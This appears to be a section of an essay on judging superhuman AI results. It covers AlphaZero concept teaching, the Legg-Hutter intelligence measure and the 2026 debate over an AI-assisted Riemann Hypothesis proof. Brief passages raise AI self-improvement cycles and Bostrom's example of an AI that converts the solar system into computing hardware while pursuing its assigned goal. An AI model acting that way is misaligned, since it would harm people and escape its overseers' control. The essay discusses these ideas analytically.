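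Ramón Alvarado raises a related objection in *Should We Replace Radiologists with Deep Learning?* (2022). He draws on a study in which Richard Levenson and colleagues used food rewards to train pigeons to sort images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. The birds became very accurate, even on slides they had never seen. Alvarado argues that if accuracy were all that mattered, hospitals would have a case for replacing radiologists with pigeons. A supporter of computational reliabilism might reply that a flock with a long enough record would deserve some trust, however odd that felt. That reply is hard to fault in principle, but another result from the same study shows the practical risk. When the pigeons had to classify suspicious masses in mammograms, they learned the training images but failed on new ones. Nobody could have predicted this from their performance on the training images,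 because the birds could do well on those by memorising them without learning to recognise tumours.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may also want to understand a system so they can do some of what it does. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero. Its network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and they treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero selected with positions along worse lines from its search, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two.

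Many such directions would mean nothing to anyone, so Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions. They counted a concept as new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong humans.

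The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first chose moves in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, and finally chose moves in a new set. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the last stage than in the first.

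The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice at guessing an engine's moves. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results against other players, so it is unclear whether the lessons would help anyone win more games. But its great strength as a study of explanation is that it tested understanding by an outcome, whether the explanation improved people's choices in new positions. People are easily satisfied by an explanation that sounds good, so their approval alone would have been weak evidence that they understood.

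AlphaZero's games had already shown that it was superhuman, and the study didn't change that judgement. It did let people use more of the program's skill without the program. Browne gained something similar from the weeks he spent on queen against rook.

### Results that nobody can use

In chess, an engine's strength is useful even if nobody understands it. An Asimov Press article notes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines. The article raises the concern that science may not benefit in the same way, because knowledge produced by AI may not fit human understanding. It calls this risk the *legibility problem*. This is separate from the problem of seeing inside a neural network, because it concerns the system's output. An AI scientist might state its findings in concepts that no human shares, perhaps in a form meant for other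 AI systems. Its discoveries would then be lost in a large body of output that no laboratory or regulator could act on.

The author claims that people cannot deploy a discovery they cannot interpret. This seems too strong. One of the author's own examples is metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for about 70 years without fully knowing how it works. The author replies that people arrived at metformin through a long chain of their own experiments. That is true, but a clinical trial would have shown its benefits just as well if a machine had proposed the molecule. Similarly, the rules of correspondence chess have since 2014 let players claim a win based on a tablebase entry, even if they have no idea how to win. In these cases, people need only know what the result is and how to apply it.

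Mathematics shows more precisely what we lose when we do not understand how a system succeeds. Terence Tao uses the term *proof digestion* for working out a proof's main ideas, simplifying them and connecting them to the rest of the subject after the proof has been found and checked. The formal proofs of 2026 were certified long before anyone could digest them. Other proofs can cite a certified theorem immediately. Many results, for example, assume that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and a correct proof of it would establish them all, even if no human had read it. But mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its theorem, because the methods may solve other problems, and they cannot reuse those methods until they have digested the proof.

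Understanding is also useful when there are too many results to test. Suppose an AI system proposed 10,000 drugs, each with a reason that nobody could follow, and hospitals could run 20 trials a year. Testing them all would take 500 years. If people understood how the drugs were supposed to work, they could discard some and test the most promising first. They could also do this if the system had a good record of ranking its own proposals, but building up that record would take trials. Asimov Press recommends creating new places to store AI findings and building systems that explain discoveries rather than make them. Builders of such systems could copy the last stage of the AlphaZero study by checking whether an explanation helps scientists predict experimental results they have not yet seen.

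### What the mechanism is needed for

An evaluator can judge that a system outperformed the best humans under stated conditions, and expect it to do so again under the same conditions, without knowing how it works. Knowing how it works becomes valuable when the conditions change. If the evaluator can create the new conditions in advance, a trial may be enough. For example, a trial would show within seconds whether a tablebase still worked if the rule for moving knights changed. But nobody can run a trial of a financial crisis or a war, so the evaluator has to work out from what is known about the system whether its past success depended on something that will no longer hold.

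Someone who knows how a system works can also predict failures that an ordinary record of its results would not show. Endgame tablebases leave out castling, a move in which the king and a rook move together, because its legality depends on whether those pieces have moved before. The composer Erik Pogosyants once published a problem in which White wins by castling with checkmate on the second move. A tablebase cannot find this solution. Castling is so rare in endings that someone could watch thousands of games without noticing the omission.

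A language model's omissions are harder to predict from its design, but some can be predicted. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models and people reach similar-looking judgements by very different routes. They describe a model's answer as a random walk through likely words, which matches the facts only when the likely words happen to be true. This is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026, even though a proof checker helped the systems. Their more specific points are more useful. Models receive text in fragments, and if a word is split in the wrong place, a model may miss a prefix that reverses the meaning. A model that reads a transcript cannot hear the tone of voice that turns a neutral sentence into a threat. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that models have become better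 at recognising sarcasm, but consider the improvement fragile.

Each of these is a guess about where to look, and an evaluator still has to test whether a particular model makes the mistake. For the most capable systems, such guesses may be the best anyone can do at present. Researchers traced KataGo's weakness to a few parts of its network only after they had seen it lose.

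## When would superhuman results amount to superintelligence?

By November 2026, AI systems had beaten the best humans at chess and Go, out-persuaded elite debaters in text chat and helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Superintelligence would require ability far above the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, and it is unclear how close these results come to that. An evaluator has to decide whether chess, Go and draughts count as three domains or one, and whether Go matters as much as negotiating a contract. Because nobody can test everything, the evaluator also has to infer some abilities from others.

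### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing domains by including every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence*, they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum is over all environments μ. An *environment* is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent together with a rule that pays 1 for a win. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The rewards also show the agent what its goal is, since a machine may not understand instructions.

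*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58.

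Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that only records which actions have brought the most reward would score higher, because it would learn something in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so they present it as a definition rather than a test.

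### Reversing a ranking

A toy case with three environments shows how much the weights matter. The first pays the agent for pressing two buttons alternately, and the others are noughts and crosses and chess. In programming language A, their descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Language B has a built-in command for chess, so chess takes 1 bit and the buttons take 3. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

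| Environment | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Total score in A** | 0.56 | 0.28 | | |
| **Total score in B** | 0.30 | 0.58 | | |

The learner is twice as intelligent as the chess program in language A and about half as intelligent in language B, although neither agent has changed. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but complexity is an exponent in the weights. If translating between two languages takes 30 bits, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^30, or about a billion. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of language can change rankings, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language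 is simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if nothing restricts the choice of language. Their construction works for any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish. For an agent that always presses the left of two buttons, they add an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments until the agent presses right, then gives no more reward. If this environment gets 99% of the weight, an agent that presses right on its first turn can score at most 0.01, however clever it is. The agent that always presses left scores the same as it would in the usual mixture. If that score is 0.3, no other agent can score more than 0.31.

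The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score in its own language, because it always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under that language's weights. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum in another language, and that any policy a computer can follow scores close to the maximum in some language. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Although nobody would choose such weights on purpose, there is no agreed definition of natural ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore states the weights whenever it assigns an agent a score.

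If one agent earns at least as much as another in every environment and more in some, it has the higher score under any weights. A system far better than the best humans in every domain would therefore count as superintelligent however anyone weighted the domains. The weights matter when a system is better at some things and worse at others.

### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses scores from tests that models have already taken. The method, which Anson Ho and colleagues described in 2025, uses item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item, so each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. It fits these values to all the available scores at once. The models need not have taken the same tests. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 link the other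 scores, much as games between two pools of chess players link the pools' ratings.

The index depends on which benchmarks exist, and developers have built many for mathematics and programming but few for running a school. A single number can also hide uneven ability. If maths and planning benchmarks are equally difficult and have the same slope, a model that scores 90% in maths and 50% in planning gets about the same *C* as one that scores 70% in both. A high index therefore cannot establish superintelligence, which requires a wide margin over people in nearly every domain. The units are also arbitrary, so the number does not show how a model compares with people.

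A single score is still a useful summary if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests and found evidence of a general factor, like the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than a single factor did.

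A general factor does not show that improving one ability improves the others. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger and newer models may do better at everything because developers trained them on more text with more computing power. Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in maths and 15, 40 and 65 in planning, so that the two scores correlate perfectly. If the developer then trains the third model only on maths until it scores 99, extending the old pattern would give a planning score of about 81, but the actual score might still be 65.

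This matters because developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. In people, one impressive ability is often a fair guide to others, but this has not always been true of machines. Legg and Hutter point out that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, but both turned out to be trivial for computers.

### SuperARC and the demand for flawlessness

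Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in SuperARC, a test they published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. SuperARC tests abstraction, inverse problems, and the prediction and generation of short sequences. Zenil treats compression as the main sign of intelligence, because a scientific theory describes many observations with a few rules.

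Newer language models did worse than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers optimise models for tests based on human intelligence. According to Hernández-Orallo, the main finding was that models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

Hernández-Orallo, who designed the rival C-test, objects that SuperARC uses a fixed collection of mostly binary sequences and does not rule out other reasonable continuations. He also disagrees with treating shared cultural knowledge as contamination, as SuperARC does. For short sequences, "print the sequence" may be the right answer. In Python, the rule `print("01"*6)` takes 13 characters and the list `print("010101010101")` takes 21, but for the sequence 0101 the rule and the list both take 13. C-test ONE accepts an item only if its rule is clearly shorter than a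 list of the terms.

Hernández-Orallo has a stake in the comparison, but these are specific faults that anyone can check. His own test also gave different results, ranking models in roughly the same order as Epoch AI's index. Two tests based on the same theory can therefore give conflicting results about whether models are improving, so basing a claim of superintelligence on either is risky.

Flawlessness is also the wrong standard for most purposes. A system that made one mistake in a million predictions would fail it, even if the best humans made thousands. No finite test could show that a system had met this standard.

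### The argument over the Riemann Hypothesis

The announcement on 20 November turned the question of breadth into a public dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the result to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

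The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that skill in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity has much in common with skill at AI research. He thinks these are the three fields in which AI has improved most over the past year, and that AI systems may be good enough at AI research within months to begin a cycle of self-improvement.

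NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk said superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the proof was intellectually harder than the work in nearly any other major field. In his view, models that struggle elsewhere lack knowledge and context. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

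In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the proof shows much less, and stresses that a talented mathematician guided the work. The proof also relied on Lean and its mathematical library, which contains over two million lines built up over years, and medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was astonishing but did not lead to much else. He also complained that the proof was inelegant and had taught mathematicians nothing general so far. That complaint may not last, since others soon cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines and mathematicians are starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

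Understanding AI leaves open whether the proof means that AI is close to the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky has warned about, or whether AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. One reader responded that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's first objection is that AI cannot yet do something that ordinary people can. This counts against Musk only if driving is a cognitive task, and Morris and colleagues define a general system by its range of non-physical tasks. His second objection is that AI learns inefficiently. That would lower its intelligence by Chollet's definition, but it does not show that the resulting skill falls short.

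### How uneven are the systems?

*Jagged intelligence* is the usual name for having powerful abilities while making basic blunders. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) illustrates it by training a small language model on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which players slide numbered tiles into order. Each solution is written as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols, and the model learns to predict the next symbol. The experiment examines how uneven ability can arise and doesn't measure it in the largest models.

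Evidence about leading models is hard to combine because it comes from tests that measure different things. METR's time horizons, for example, are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. In forecasting, the best AI systems roughly match top professionals but have not clearly surpassed them. These results are hard to reconcile with Musk's claim, even without considering robotics.

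Ability may be uneven within mathematics too. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers wrote that language models did not seem to be better than all humans at every aspect of the subject, because models that fast would otherwise have already produced many more results. He expected this assessment to date quickly. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 results. This removes his main reason for doubt, but it does not show that the models are better at everything. They could produce that many results by solving only the kinds of problem they are very good at.

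Defector suggests that AI does best in deductive fields, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, and worse in fields that depend on experiments. Its example is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens but failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence of uneven ability, because no human has produced one either. The point about experiments is stronger, because an AI system can test a proof in minutes but may have to wait months to find out whether a drug works.

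### Why name the sign in advance?

Someone who chooses a sign of superintelligence after seeing the results can nearly always find one. Suppose there are 50 famous feats, and a narrow AI system has a 5% chance of achieving each, independently of the others. Its chance of achieving at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A broadly capable system would almost certainly achieve at least one too, so a feat picked out afterwards does little to distinguish the two systems.

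If an observer names one feat beforehand, the narrow system still has only a 5% chance of achieving it. If the broad system has an 80% chance, success multiplies the odds that the system is broad by 0.8/0.05, or 16. These figures are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky emphasises that people named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance.

The historical record supports him only in part. The clearest case is Andrew Sutherland, who later confirmed which axioms the proof used. Häggström quotes him as saying in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". In December 2024, Yudkowsky told readers to imagine hearing that an AI had proved the hypothesis, because one day they would, but he did not say there what else such an AI would be able to do.

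Older references often used proving the Riemann hypothesis as a harmless-sounding goal for an AI that is already extremely powerful, not as a test of whether it is powerful. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

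Naming a sign in advance prevents people from choosing a convenient one later, but the sign may still be poor. A useful prediction would also have specified how much human help was allowed and which other abilities should follow. Sutherland spoke of an AI that could prove the hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved it together.

Sceptics who respond to each success by naming another thing AI cannot do are also choosing the test after seeing the result. Marcus has a mixed record here. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, which fits the results so far. But Häggström notes that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann Hypothesis.

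Most forecasters were surprised too. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. Some people concluded that the Riemann Hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who also warns about advanced AI, as replying that if so, much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

### What evidence would separate the readings?

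Yudkowsky's claim and the doubt about weddings are compatible, because he was talking about tasks that people can test. The proof can be read in three ways, which predict different gains over earlier models.

| Task | Progress is limited to formal proof | Progress extends to anything testable | Progress extends to nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | large gain | large gain | large gain |
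| Finding cheaper ways to train AI | small gain | large gain | large gain |
| Planning a wedding | small gain | small gain | large gain |

Proving more theorems would not help to choose between these readings. A large gain in AI research would count against the first, and only gains on tasks like the third would support Musk's claim. A failure at wedding planning would refute Musk's claim but barely count against Yudkowsky's.

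Developers could test for transfer most directly by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them extra training in mathematics, and comparing the two at planning. Outsiders can only compare a new model with an older one, which will differ in many other ways. They could at least choose the tasks before the new model's release, recruit the best human planners, and record what each reading predicts. To test Alexandr Wang's explanation, they would also give the model the guest list, the budget and the suppliers' phone numbers. If it still planned the wedding badly, lack of context would not be the reason. Couples' opinions could mislead the evaluators, but it is easy to check whether the caterer arrived and how much the wedding cost.

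The proof may offer a little evidence about planning. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that superhuman research has arrived before broad real-world autonomy, and that this order is lucky for safety. A reader asked how research differs from such autonomy, since neither has to involve a robot. Keeping a search going for weeks across 175,000 files seems to take some of the same skills as managing a large project. But Lean reports errors immediately, whereas a project manager may not discover a mistake until much later, such as a double booking found on the day of a wedding.

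If the second reading is right, the uneven abilities of today's AI systems may not last. A system that was superhuman at AI research but poor at planning would not be a superintelligence. But its developers could use it to design a successor that planned better.
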